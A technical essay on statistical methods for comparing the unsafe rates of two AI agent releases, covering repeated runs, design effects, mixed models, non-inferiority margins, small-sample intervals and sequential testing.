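Every row has 1,000 runs per version (nK), so the run-noise term is the same throughout. Only the number of tasks affects the first term, so that number should be as large as possible. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) proves that, for coding agents tested on many variants of a problem, a given number of runs yields the most precise average when each variant is run once. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, reach the same conclusion. They calculate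 that when tasks differ greatly in difficulty, running 100 tasks 4 times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 tasks 40 times each.

Running 500 tasks twice each may be better than running 1,000 tasks once. The MDE is only about 0.3 points higher, and the developer can estimate ω² and the run noise, which isn't possible with one run per task.

This comparison assumes that new tasks are free, but someone has to build and check each one. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, give a formula for the best number of runs when tasks have a price. Adapted to a comparison of two versions, it is

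best K = √( (σ²A + σ²B)/ω² × cost of a new task / cost of one run of each version ).

If a new task costs as much as 20 pairs of runs, the best K is about 9. With a budget that covers the cost of 3,000 pairs of runs, a developer could build 142 tasks and run each version once per task, for an MDE of 9.4 points. The same budget would pay for 100 tasks with ten runs per version on each, for an MDE of 5.8 points. Even if a new task cost only half as much as a pair of runs, two runs per version on each task would be slightly better than one.

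Zhou and colleagues themselves see much less value in repetition. They ran 16 models five times each on 99 programming problems and estimated that even unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the noisiest. They recommend two or three runs as a pilot and spending the rest of the budget on new problems. But their percentages apply to the score of one model. Most of the variance in that score comes from some problems being harder than others, which repetition can't change, whereas a paired comparison already cancels much of it.

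In the 100-task example, unlimited repetition would narrow the interval for the old version's unsafe rate by 23% and the interval for the change between versions by 57%. The advice to put new problems first is sound for ranking models on a leaderboard, but it understates the value of repeats for a developer comparing two similar releases. The size of that understatement depends on run noise, which differs widely between suites and has to be measured.

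Repeats are also the better choice when no more tasks of the right kind exist, an exception Mustahsan and colleagues make to their rule. Another option is to reword the existing tasks. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) worked out how best to use a limited number of model calls on a multiple-choice knowledge test. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, so the plan used all the available questions first. It then varied the wording of the prompt, because repeating the same prompt can't average out a model's sensitivity to wording. Rewording agent tasks takes some care, because the danger in each task has to stay the same.

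### Pooled runs and the design effect

If a developer runs each version ten times on each of 100 tasks, the standard error of the average change is √(0.043/100), or 2.1 points. Treating the 1,000 pairs of runs as 1,000 independent tasks would give √(0.16/1,000), or 1.3 points, which is too small. Runs on the same task share that task's peculiarities, so a second run adds less information than a new task would. If the average change over the wider class were zero, but individual tasks still moved up and down as in the example, treating the pairs as independent would produce a false alarm about 23% of the time instead of 5%.

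Milletarì and Kundu demonstrate the problem by simulating 20 runs of each of 20 tasks, whose success probabilities they drew at random between 0 and 1. Pooling all 400 runs gave a standard error of 2.5 points, but the correct one was 7.3. As they added runs, up to 100 per task, the pooled standard error kept shrinking although there were still only 20 tasks. In the programming benchmark of Zhou and colleagues, pooled intervals were about half as wide as they should have been for predicting performance on new problems. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent entries on their leaderboard were too close to tell apart.

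Mustahsan and colleagues make this mistake when they recommend the pooled formula for the standard error, which divides by the total number of runs. The variance split later in their paper contradicts it. For the old version in the example, with ten runs on each task, the pooled formula gives a standard error of 1.3 points, while the variance split gives 3.2.

The *design effect* is the factor by which pooling understates the variance. For groups of m results each, it is

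design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ is now the correlation between results in the same group, and no longer the correlation between versions. If results in a group have nothing in common, ρ is 0 and the design effect is 1. If they are always identical, ρ is 1 and the design effect is m, so the whole group is worth a single result. Dividing the number of results by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*.

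For repeated runs in a comparison of two versions, ρ is the share of the single-run variance that belongs to the task:

ρ = ω² / (ω² + σ²A + σ²B) = 0.03/0.16 ≈ 0.19.

With ten runs, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1875, or about 2.7, so the 1,000 pairs of runs give as much information as 372 tasks run once. With unlimited runs, the effective sample size would approach 533 tasks, which is the earlier floor expressed as a sample size.

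When every task has the same number of runs, the developer can avoid that calculation by averaging each task's runs first. Each task then contributes one paired difference, and the standard error is the standard deviation of those 100 differences divided by √100. McNemar's test no longer applies, since the differences are now fractions. *ClawsBench* (2026), which tests office agents in simulated workspaces, does the same with a *bootstrap*. This method redraws whole tasks at random many times and uses the spread of the resulting averages as the margin of error.

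A developer who does need ρ should estimate it from the paired differences, because the value for single scores can be very different. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), a study of agents that write to their own memory, used groups of runs that started from the same random seed. The design effect was 3.75 for single scores. The ordinary standard error needed almost no correction for differences between a treated run and a control run with the same seed, because the seed's shared effect on both runs cancelled.

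Pairing doesn't always help so much. In *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), coding agents repeated each task 13 times, and the design effect for paired differences ranged from 2.4 to 12.4, depending on the model and the outcome. Thirteen repeats were therefore worth about five independent results at best and barely more than one at worst. In the worst case, nearly all the variance came from real differences between tasks, so repeating the same tasks was almost a waste of money.

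### Related tasks

The design effect also applies when tasks resemble one another. Many suites contain families of tasks made by varying a single original, and a new model version that does better on one task in a family may well do better on the others.

Suppose the 100 tasks consist of 25 scenarios with four variants each, and the paired differences within a scenario have a correlation of 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9, so the suite provides about as much information as 53 independent tasks. With one run per task, the minimum detectable effect (MDE) rises from 11.2 to 15.4 points.

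*AURA-Eval* (2026), an agent-safety suite, has 1,249 test cases derived from 152 recordings of agents at work, about eight per recording. If results for cases from the same recording had a correlation of 0.2, the suite would carry about as much information as 510 independent cases, and at 0.5 about as much as 270. *AURA-Eval* accounts for this correlation by resampling whole recordings, with all their test cases, to calculate confidence intervals. This method also accounts for any repeated runs, because all runs of a test case are resampled together with its recording.

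The correction can be large even for well-known tests. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Miller found that accounting for shared passages made the standard error of a model's score about three times as large, which reduces the effective sample size to about 1,000 questions. On another reading test with about three questions per passage, the standard error grew by only 10%.

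Tasks can be similar without their results being highly correlated. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, the journal and grant scenarios were nearly identical but had very different unsafe rates. The safe approach is to record which tasks share an origin and calculate the correlation from the results.

### Why a lower temperature is no remedy

A language model's *temperature* setting controls how randomly it chooses words. At temperature 0, the model always takes the most likely next word. A model can have a different unsafe rate at temperature 0 than at its usual setting, so testing at 0 to remove run noise may give a misleading estimate of the usual rate.

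Suppose an agent's safety on each task depends on a single choice, and at its normal temperature it picks the unsafe option 20% of the time. At temperature 0 it would always pick the safe option, so its measured unsafe rate would be zero. A successor that picked the unsafe option 40% of the time at normal temperature would also score zero, so the test would not detect that the risk had doubled for customers who run the agent at that temperature.

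Even where lowering the temperature leaves the average score unchanged, it can turn run noise into variance between questions, which repeated runs can't reduce. Miller considers true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0, every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below it becomes 0. The run noise disappears, but the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for a single run is 1/4 in both cases, but at the normal temperature two thirds of it is run noise, which the developer can reduce by repeating runs. Wang found the same pattern in real results from a test of code reasoning. The total was about the same at temperatures 0.8 and 0.2, but run noise was the larger part at 0.8 and variance between questions was the larger part at 0.2.

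Even temperature 0 doesn't guarantee consistent behaviour in safety tests. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) repeated 876 harmful prompts on four models at several temperatures. Llama 3.1 8B's decisions flipped between refusing and complying at a rate of 23.6% at temperature 1 and 5.1% at temperature 0. Average compliance across the models also changed with temperature and was lowest at temperature 1, possibly because some answers were too incoherent to count as help. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) cites earlier work in which changing the temperature or similar settings substantially raised the rate of harmful answers. Since the direction of the effect seems to depend on the model and the prompts, a developer can't correct for it afterwards.

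Miller recommends a way to eliminate run noise without changing the model's behaviour. On a multiple-choice question that the model answers immediately, an evaluator can use the probability the model assigns to the right answer instead of sampling an answer. This doesn't work for an agent, whose outcome depends on a long series of steps and on how the environment responds to each, so repeated runs are the only general method.

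Developers can no longer set the temperature on many current models. According to Nette's *Options and Reasoning Effort*, a guide for programmers, the newest Claude models and OpenAI's models from GPT-5.1 on reject requests that set it. Gemini ignores the setting without an error message, as does DeepSeek when reasoning, so a developer could wrongly believe that a test ran at temperature 0.

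## Whether the suite is the target or a sample

Suppose the developer has now run each version ten times on each of the 100 tasks, and the unsafe rate has again fallen from 20% to 16%. For these 100 tasks alone, the standard error of the change is 1.1 points, and the 95% interval runs from a fall of 6.2 points to a fall of 1.8. The change is statistically significant, so the developer can say that the new version is safer on the suite. For the wider class of tasks, the standard error is 2.1 points, and the interval runs from a fall of 8.1 points to a rise of 0.1. Because that interval includes zero, the developer can't quite say that the new version is safer on tasks of this kind.

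### One result with two error bars

For the fixed-suite question, ω² drops out of the variance formula and leaves only run noise:

MDE on the fixed suite = 2.8 × √((σ²A + σ²B) / (nK)).

| Runs per version on each task | MDE for these 100 tasks (points) | MDE for the wider class (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1 | 11.2 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| 20 | 2.3 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 5.0 |

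With one run, the smallest detectable change is about the same whether the developer is asking about these tasks or about the wider class of tasks. With more runs, it keeps falling for the fixed suite but levels off near 5 points for the wider class. With ten runs, the developer has a 94% chance of detecting a true 4-point change on these tasks and a 49% chance of detecting the same change in the wider class.

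Keller and colleagues (NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) call performance on the fixed questions *benchmark accuracy* and performance on all similar questions *generalized accuracy*. They estimated both for 22 language models. NIST's announcement of the paper, *New Report*, shows the results for GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. The intervals for generalized accuracy are wider, and NIST points out that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. This is true of the two releases in the example.

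The usual standard error suits questions about the wider class of tasks but is too large for questions about the fixed suite. Using it for the fixed suite is a harmless mistake. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) proves that several kinds of interval designed for new problems still cover the true score on the fixed ones, and are only wider than necessary. In the paper's extreme case, a model always solves half the problems and never solves the other half. It scores 50% on every run, yet the usual formula still gives that score an error bar.

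The opposite mistake, using the fixed-suite error bar to make a claim about the wider class, is dangerous, and more runs make it worse. Suppose the average change over the wider class is zero, but individual tasks move up and down as in the example. A developer who made this mistake would raise a false alarm 28% of the time with ten runs per task and 69% with a hundred.

How much the two error bars differ in size depends on the suite. NIST compares two sets of questions on which a group of models scored about 83%. One set has word problems about small tables of data, and the other has questions about whether logical arguments are valid. The models were more consistent on each table question, but the table questions differed more from one another. A fixed-suite error bar would therefore be much smaller than a wider-class one for the table questions, while the two would be closer in size for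 the logic questions.

### The case for the fixed suite

Ye argues for treating the suite as the target because anyone who repeated the evaluation would use the same problems, so differences between problems are not a matter of luck. Ye means this to apply to scores on a published benchmark, comparisons of two models on the same problems, and audits of a fixed collection.

Many safety tasks fit this description, because someone chose each one for a reason. Suppose a customer's agent once forwarded private messages after reading a hidden instruction in an email. The developer fixes the fault and adds the case to the suite as a regression test, which checks that an old fault has not come back. The developer wants to know whether the agent now handles that email safely, so how it would handle a different email is irrelevant to this test.

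Treating the suite as a sample is also difficult, because nobody draws safety tasks at random. Milletarì and Kundu treat tasks as independent draws from a population, but they call this a modelling assumption that the construction of a benchmark does not guarantee, and they warn that deliberately selected tasks may need a different model. Zhou and colleagues used the 100 most recent public problems on a programming site, and they concede that this is a complete count of one short period, not a random sample. The problem is worse for a safety suite, because no one has a list of all the harmful requests and poisoned emails that agents will meet. An error bar for the wider class therefore describes a population that no one can define exactly.

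### The case for the wider class

Users will bring tasks that aren't in the suite, though. Wang accepts that the choice of questions can be ignored when the goal is to master a specific list, as in a driving theory test with published questions, but argues that most evaluations are meant to measure the underlying ability. When a developer announces that a release is safer, customers will surely take this to mean that it is safer with their own inboxes and files.

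Training can also fit a model to the known tasks. Wang imagines two models that can answer only questions that leaked into their training data. Each of the 100 test questions had a one-half chance of leaking to each model, and one model happened to receive a few more. That model scores higher however often the evaluator repeats the test, but it is no better at anything else.

A developer's own safety training can cause a worse problem than Wang's case, because it isn't random. Suppose the old version always failed 20 tasks, the developer trained on ten of them, and the new version passes those ten and otherwise behaves as before. The unsafe rate on the suite drops by 10 points, and McNemar's exact test gives p = 0.002 for ten improvements and no deteriorations, although the risk to a customer with other tasks has not changed. The wider-class error bar doesn't account for this either. Both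 calculations assume that the suite is a fair sample, which is no longer true once the developer has trained on it. Detecting the problem requires tasks that were not used in training.

Results that carry over to new benchmark-like tasks may still not represent all real-world uses, as Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*. Across 22 agent benchmarks, they also compared the reliability of rankings of models with that of rankings of complete systems, each of which is a model in a given scaffold (the software that connects it to its tools). On a scale where 1 means a perfectly reliable ranking, the system rankings scored between 0.94 and 0.99, but the model rankings scored between 0.15 and 0.84. Adding infinitely many similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.1. They measured success at tasks, not safety, but a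 customer who puts the new release into a different scaffold has similar reason to be cautious about its safety results.

Whether to treat the suite as the target or a sample should depend on the claim. A fixed-suite interval can support "The faults we knew about have not come back", which is about the suite, but not "The new version is safer", which is about the wider class of tasks. A developer with repeated runs can calculate intervals for both the suite and the wider class from the same data, so it has little excuse for publishing only the narrower one.

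### What a mixed model adds

For the wider-class question, Keller and colleagues recommend a *generalized linear mixed model*. Instead of averaging the results directly, the evaluator writes down a formula for the probability p that a run is unsafe and fits it to all the runs at once. For two releases it could be

log(p / (1 − p)) = average level + version effect + task effect + task-by-version effect.

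The left side is the logarithm of the odds. The version effect applies only to the new release and measures the change. The task effect allows some tasks to be more dangerous than others for both versions. The task-by-version effect allows the update to help on some tasks and hurt on others, so its spread corresponds to ω². The evaluator assumes that the task effects come from a bell curve and estimates its width, rather than estimating a separate number for each task. Hardy and colleagues fit a larger model of the same type that adds terms for scaffolds.

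These assumptions buy precision, and each of them can fail:

- Effects add up on the log-odds scale. An update that halves the odds takes a task from a 50% risk to 33%, but takes another from 5% only to 2.6%.
- The effects follow bell curves. A version that is always unsafe on 20 tasks and never on the other 80 doesn't fit that shape.
- In the model of Hardy and colleagues, the effects are also independent of each other. Safety training aimed at the tasks where the old version did worst would break this assumption.

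A hurried analyst is more likely to leave out the task-by-version term than any other. Leaving it out means assuming that the update multiplied the odds by the same factor on every task, and it makes the error bar too small, much as pooling repeated runs does. Estimating this term, like estimating ω², requires repeated runs.

According to NIST, a well-specified mixed model gives about the same estimates of generalized accuracy as simple averaging, with narrower intervals and some ways to check its assumptions. Evaluators already use such models on agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a joint government exercise on cybersecurity agents that used *HiBayES*, a framework of this kind from the UK's AI Security Institute. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) used a mixed model to compare successive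 versions of Gemini. But Keller and colleagues had data from 22 models, and a developer comparing two releases has data from only two. For that developer, the average of the paired differences seems the better default, with the mixed model as a check. The mixed model also estimates the version effect in log-odds, so the developer has to convert it before quoting a change in percentage points.

### A certain change can be too small to matter

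Wang gives an example of a difference between two models that can be established with near certainty and may still be unimportant. One model has a 60% chance of answering each of 100 true-or-false questions correctly, and the other has a 61% chance on each. With one answer per question, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, too large to detect a 1-point gap reliably. Collecting more answers per question can bring the result as close to certainty as desired. An 80% chance of detecting the gap takes about 375 answers to every question from each model. Because the gap is the same on every question, ω² is zero, so the result also holds for the wider class.

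Wang concludes that evaluators need a separate standard for how large an effect has to be. If each model could answer many times and submit its most common answer, both would score 100%, and the difference between them would vanish in practice. But submitting the most common answer can't undo an action an agent has already taken, such as sending an email. A one-point rise in the unsafe rate may be trivial if the unsafe action is a rude reply, and serious if it is a leaked password and the agent handles a million inboxes. Statistics can't set the standard, but without one, a developer can't tell whether a statistically significant change matters or whether an insignificant one is small enough to accept.

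### Why "no significant difference" is not reassurance

In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-27B had the same unsafe rate. The paired 95% interval for the difference ran from −16.2 to +16.2 points, so the matching rates do not show that the two models are equally safe.

If the new version in the example were truly 8 points more dangerous, a comparison with 100 tasks and one run each would find no significant difference nearly half the time. A developer who releases whenever the test finds no significant difference is more likely to pass with a small, noisy suite than with a large one.

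Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, compare two release rules for an upgrade that is 20 points worse, when the developer would tolerate 5 and the standard error is 10. Releasing the upgrade unless it is significantly worse than the tolerance lets it through 56% of the time, while requiring evidence that it is within the tolerance reduces that to less than 0.1%.

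They also simulated upgrades tested on 32 categories of task, with 512 test cases in each. One category got worse by 2.2 points, which exceeded the tolerance of 2. The first rule released the upgrade in 99.7% of trials and the second in 2.6%. With a single category, the first rule released it in 92.7% of trials. The rate was higher with 32 categories because the usual correction for multiple checks makes each check harder to trigger. The decline was only 0.2 points beyond the tolerance, so 99.7% is not the rate at which the rule would miss a serious decline. But the simulation shows that correcting for false alarms can make a release decision less safe.

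### The non-inferiority test

Medical researchers use a standard procedure, the *non-inferiority test*, to show that a cheaper or gentler treatment is not unacceptably worse than the current one. They first choose a margin, the largest worsening they would tolerate. They then assume that the new treatment is worse by at least that margin, and reject the assumption only if the data provide strong enough evidence against it. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) sets out the procedure for two prediction models tested on the same data.

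In practice the developer calculates the usual 95% confidence interval for the change, and the new version passes if the unfavourable end of that interval is below the margin. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) notes that this is the same as a one-sided test at the 2.5% level, so a version that is worse by exactly the margin passes about one time in 40.

With a margin of 3 points, the new version fails the original comparison, which used one run per task. Its measured unsafe rate was 4 points lower, but the interval ran from an improvement of 11.8 points to a deterioration of 3.8, which exceeds the margin. With ten runs per task, the interval for the wider class extends only to a deterioration of 0.1 points, so the new version passes whether the suite is treated as the target or as a sample.

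To plan such a test, the developer puts the distance between the margin and the expected true change where the sample-size formula had the change itself. If the update is expected to leave safety as it was, that distance is the whole margin:

n = 7.85 × (ω² + (σ²A + σ²B)/K) / margin².

For a margin of 3 points and 80% power, the example requires roughly the following numbers of tasks:

| Runs per version on each task | Tasks needed, fixed-suite question | Tasks needed, wider-class question |
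|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,130 | 1,400 |
| 5 | 230 | 490 |
| 10 | 110 | 380 |
| 20 | 60 | 320 |

Twelve runs per version on these 100 tasks are enough to answer the fixed-suite question. Answering it for the wider class requires at least about 260 tasks, however many runs are done on each. With 100 tasks and one run each, an equally safe successor would pass only about 11% of the time.

These numbers depend heavily on the true change. With one run per task, the comparison needs only about 260 tasks if the successor is really 4 points safer, because that puts it 7 points from the margin. It needs about 3,100 if the successor is 1 point worse, which is still tolerable.

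An *equivalence test* requires both ends of the interval to lie within the margin, so it also rules out an improvement of more than 3 points. It needs about 1,870 tasks instead of 1,400. This test suits a developer who wants to show that moving a model to different hardware has not changed its behaviour. For a new release, where an improvement is welcome, the one-sided test is enough.

### Choosing the margin

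The developer has to fix the margin before seeing the results. In the original comparison, raising the margin from 3 points to 4 changes a failure to a pass, so a developer who set the margin afterwards could choose the result. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* bases the margin on the smallest difference of practical interest or on a previously stated tolerance, and uses 2 points for its own accuracy comparisons.

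Medical margins can be much wider. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) cites a trial of lower doses and shorter courses of an antibiotic for children with pneumonia, which used an 8-point margin and a 90% interval. In the example, an 8-point margin would need only about 200 tasks, even with a 95% interval and one run per task, but it would also allow the unsafe rate to rise from 20% to nearly 28%.

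*Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026), a study of image-generating models, sets its margin at half of the comparison method's benefit, or twice the standard error of the original model's score if that is larger. The first part works fairly well for safety. If earlier safety training had cut the unsafe rate from 40% to 20%, the rate could rise by at most 10 points in the next release. The second part would be a bad rule for releases. The old version's score on 100 single runs has a standard error of 4 points, so the margin would be at least 8 points, and a developer could loosen the safety standard by running a smaller test.

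### Who bears the cost of each error

Passing a more dangerous version mostly harms users and people who never chose to use the agent, such as those whose messages it forwards. If an acceptable version fails, the developer loses time and sales, and customers wait longer for a better product. An ordinary significance test fails a new version only if there is strong evidence that it is more dangerous, so uncertainty favours the developer. A non-inferiority test instead requires strong evidence that the new version is not worse by more than a set margin. That seems fairer, because it is the developer who can reduce the uncertainty by paying for more tasks and runs.

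The arrangement can block improvements, as Zhang and colleagues found. They retrained small networks that recognise handwritten digits and required accuracy on each of the ten digits to stay within 3 points of the old network's, using a very cautious test with about 36 examples per digit. The proposed updates were slightly more accurate on average than the old network, but every one failed the test, so the procedure always kept the old network. Keeping the old version is also not always the safe choice, because if it has a known weakness that the new version repairs, delay exposes users to that weakness for longer.

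Regulation can also tempt developers to claim too much. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a category for "similarly safe or safer" models. Developers need not publish certain safety summaries for these models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Under METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the code, they can also skip some six-monthly reassessments and need not give outside evaluators access. A comparison of unsafe rates would be only part of the case for "similarly safe or safer" status. But if "no significant difference" counted as evidence of similar safety, a developer could face less scrutiny because its test was too weak to detect a difference.

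Repeating the procedure creates two further problems. First, a developer who tests many candidates on the same tasks can pass a harmful one by chance. When Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates, all slightly beyond the tolerance, at least one passed in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the significance level by 100 cut this to 3.0%. Second, small declines add up over successive releases, even if each is within the tolerance. Five releases, each 3 points worse than the last, would raise the unsafe rate from 20% to 35%. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing every release with one fixed reference version, or setting a total tolerance for the whole series.

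## Simulations of small suites and rare failures

The standard formulas for 95% intervals and 5% false-alarm rates are approximate, and they become less accurate as suites shrink and failures become rarer. A developer can't measure the error on real releases, because nobody knows their true unsafe rates. In a simulation, the researcher chooses the true rates and generates thousands of artificial test results from them. The researcher then measures the share of intervals that contain the true value, called the *coverage*, and how often the statistical tests find a difference between two identical models.

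### How often a 95% interval contains the true rate

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they simulated 200 tests at each of four lengths (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). The CLT is the central limit theorem. It explains why averages of many independent results roughly follow a bell curve, and so why 95% intervals of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors usually work. With 100 questions, these intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

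That figure is an average over all possible rates, and safety suites often work at the low end, where the problem is much worse. For a single rate and 100 independent tasks, the coverage can be worked out exactly:

| True unsafe rate | Ordinary 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 92% |
| 5% | 88% | 97% |
| 20% | 93% | 94% |

A version with a true unsafe rate of 1% has a 37% chance of completing 100 tasks without a failure. When that happens, the estimated standard error is zero, so the ordinary confidence interval shrinks to the single point 0%. With one, two or three failures, the interval extends below zero, which is impossible for a rate.

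### The Wilson and Bayesian intervals

Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements for a single model's score. The *Wilson interval*, from 1927, differs from the ordinary one in a single step. The ordinary interval uses the standard error at the observed rate. Wilson's method tries out every possible true rate p, calculates the standard error that p itself would produce, and keeps p if the observed rate is within 1.96 of those standard errors:

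|observed rate − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

The old version in the 100-task example was unsafe on 20 tasks. If its true rate were 28%, the standard error would be 4.5 points and the observed 20% would be 1.8 standard errors away. This is within the 1.96 cutoff for a 95% interval, so the interval includes 28%. It excludes 30%, because the observed rate would then be 2.2 standard errors away. The exact limits are 13.3% and 28.9%, compared with 12.2% and 27.8% for the ordinary interval.

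The *Bayesian interval* starts from a prior, which states how plausible each rate is before the test. Bowyer and colleagues treat every rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After k unsafe and n − k safe results, the plausibility of each rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + k and 1 + n − k. Cutting off 2.5% of the probability at each end leaves the interval. For the old version, the distribution is Beta(21, 81) and the interval is about 13% to 29%, nearly the same as Wilson's.

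Comparing two versions on the same tasks takes more work. In their paired simulation, Bowyer and colleagues drew a true rate for each model and a correlation between them, usually positive, and generated matching pairs of results. Their Bayesian method then has four steps:

1. Draw 10,000 guesses at the two rates and the correlation from the prior.
2. Calculate how probable each guess makes the observed table of matching and differing verdicts.
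3. Redraw from the guesses, choosing each in proportion to that probability.
4. Subtract one rate from the other in every redrawn guess, and take the middle 95% of the differences.

With few questions, the Bayesian intervals had close to the right coverage, and all the non-Bayesian ones had too little. However, when the researchers set the two true rates equal, the ordinary paired interval did about as well as the Bayesian one. It did worse only as the difference between the rates grew. Successive releases tend to have similar rates, so this problem matters less for them than for comparisons of very different models.

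A simpler Bayesian calculation suits the example. Bowyer and colleagues use it for another four-way table, of true and false positives and negatives. Assuming beforehand that every split among the four cells is equally plausible has the same effect as adding one imaginary task to each cell. The counts of 74, 6, 10 and 10 become 75, 7, 11 and 11, and the interval for the change runs from an improvement of about 12 points to a deterioration of about 4. The ordinary paired interval was −11.8 to +3.8, so the choice of method makes little difference here.

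The Bayesian calculation also gives an 83% probability that the new version is safer. This figure comes from the same 10-to-6 split as the exact test's p-value of 0.45, though it may sound more encouraging. The prior probability was 50%, with no weight given to the possibility that nothing had changed.

The methods give different results when failures are rare. Suppose both versions are safe on all 100 tasks. Every paired difference is zero, so the ordinary interval for the change runs from 0 to 0, and the new version would pass a non-inferiority test with any margin. The Bayesian interval runs from −2.9 to +2.9 points, so the new version would narrowly pass with a margin of 3 points and fail with a margin of 2. This result depends heavily on the prior because the data contain so little information. Bowyer and colleagues tested what happens when the prior is wrong, including a case where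 the true rates clustered around 17%. The Bayesian intervals were too wide, though less so as the data grew. For a release decision, an interval that is too wide is better than one that is too narrow.

### The case for the ordinary formulas

Bowyer and colleagues don't dispute that large-sample methods work when their assumptions hold, and their published abstract calls these methods appropriate for benchmarks with thousands of examples. They set no sample size at which the ordinary formulas become safe, because it depends on the case. They argue for the alternatives on grounds of convenience, since these are no harder to use, do no worse on large suites, and took at most a fifth of a second to compute. That seems right for a single score. For a comparison with repeated runs, where each task contributes a fraction and failures are fairly common, the ordinary paired interval is still the easiest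 sound choice.

Improving an interval that assumes independent tasks won't help if the tasks are related. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this with a small mathematics model's real answers to school problems generated from templates. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems and checked whether the ordinary interval contained the model's score on the whole collection. It did in 99% of draws when the problems came from 100 different templates, but in only 51% when they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each. With 10 templates, the scores varied more than three times as much from draw to draw, but the intervals were no wider.

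Resampling whole templates, as *AURA-Eval* does with its 152 recordings, raised coverage only to 85%, because 10 templates are too few to estimate how much templates differ. Qiu raised coverage to between 93% and 98% on the concentrated designs by estimating the correlation from other questions and widening the intervals to match. A developer comparing releases on 100 tasks from 10 scenarios could widen the intervals the same way, estimating the correlation from the paired differences in earlier comparisons.

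### Five paired tests on 500 items

Kotawala checked the tests by simulation. The simulated models had success rates between 50% and 90% and varying correlation, and each comparison used 500 shared items. Kotawala ran 1,500 trials in each of five settings, first with no true difference and then with a difference that, by the sample-size formula, should be detected 80% of the time.

| Test | Largest departure from a 5% false-alarm rate (points) | Median power | Largest departure from 80% power (points) |
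|---|---|---|---|
| McNemar, asymptotic | 0.9 | 79% | 5.3 |
| McNemar, mid-p | 0.8 | 79% | 5.9 |
| Paired bootstrap | 0.9 | 79% | 5.2 |
| McNemar, exact | 1.1 | 76% | 10.2 |
| McNemar, continuity-corrected | 1.1 | 76% | 10.6 |

The continuity-corrected test makes the asymptotic test stricter by subtracting 1 from the difference between the two counts of changed verdicts. The paired bootstrap finds a difference if the middle 95% of its resampled averages excludes zero.

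At this size, the choice of test changes power by a few percentage points and has very little other effect. The exact test's false-alarm rate was never below 3.9%, whereas Fagerland and colleagues found an average of 2.6% with 65 to 100 pairs. But the simulated models failed on roughly a tenth of the items or more. If two versions each failed on 1% of 500 tasks, they would disagree on at most about ten, and the tests would have all the same problems as with small samples.

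Kotawala also checked the sample-size formula on real results. For three pairs of language models, drawing the prescribed number of questions at random from a public leaderboard gave 80% to 83% power. With a fifth fewer questions, power was about 70%.

### Looking again until a difference appears

All these error rates assume that the developer fixes the amount of testing in advance and checks the results once. In practice, a developer may be tempted to add runs when the results are inconclusive and check again. Each extra check makes it more likely that noise alone will cross the significance threshold at some point, and a developer who stops at the first crossing won't do the further runs that might have shrunk the difference.

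Suppose a developer unknowingly compares a model with itself. The developer runs all 100 tasks, tests for a difference at the 5% level, and adds another full pass if the test finds none. The chance of a false alarm is about 8% if the developer tests up to two times, 14% for up to five and 19% for up to ten. The reported change also tends to be too large, because the developer stops early only when the measured difference is large.

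False findings become much more common when results are checked more often. In *AV-AIVAT*, Li, Chen and Huang (2026) shifted the payoffs of 71,439 poker hands played by language-model agents so that the true average was zero. They simulated 2,000 evaluations of up to 5,000 hands each, checking an ordinary 95% confidence interval after every hand from the 30th. The interval excluded zero at some point in 61% of the evaluations, and half of these false findings came within 59 hands.

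One remedy is to set the number of looks at the data beforehand. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) does this with *group sequential testing*, a method from clinical trials that applies the same stricter threshold at each look. With five looks, a difference must exceed about 2.41 standard errors instead of 1.96. The test can need up to about 23% more data than a single-look test, so a comparison that needed 780 tasks might need up to 960, but it can stop much earlier if the change is large.

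A second remedy lets evaluators check the results as often as they like. Kotawala treats the discordant pairs as a series of bets against a fair coin. The bettor starts with 1 unit and spreads it over many guesses about how biased the coin is. After each result, the stake on each guess grows or shrinks according to how well that guess predicted it. If the coin is fair, the chance that the total ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so a total of 20 counts as significant whenever it occurs.

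In the 100-task example, the 10-to-6 split leaves the bettor with about 0.48 units, less than at the start. With 16 discordant pairs, the betting test requires a 14-to-2 split for significance, while the exact test requires 13 to 3. If all the changes go the same way, the betting test requires eight of them, two more than the exact test.

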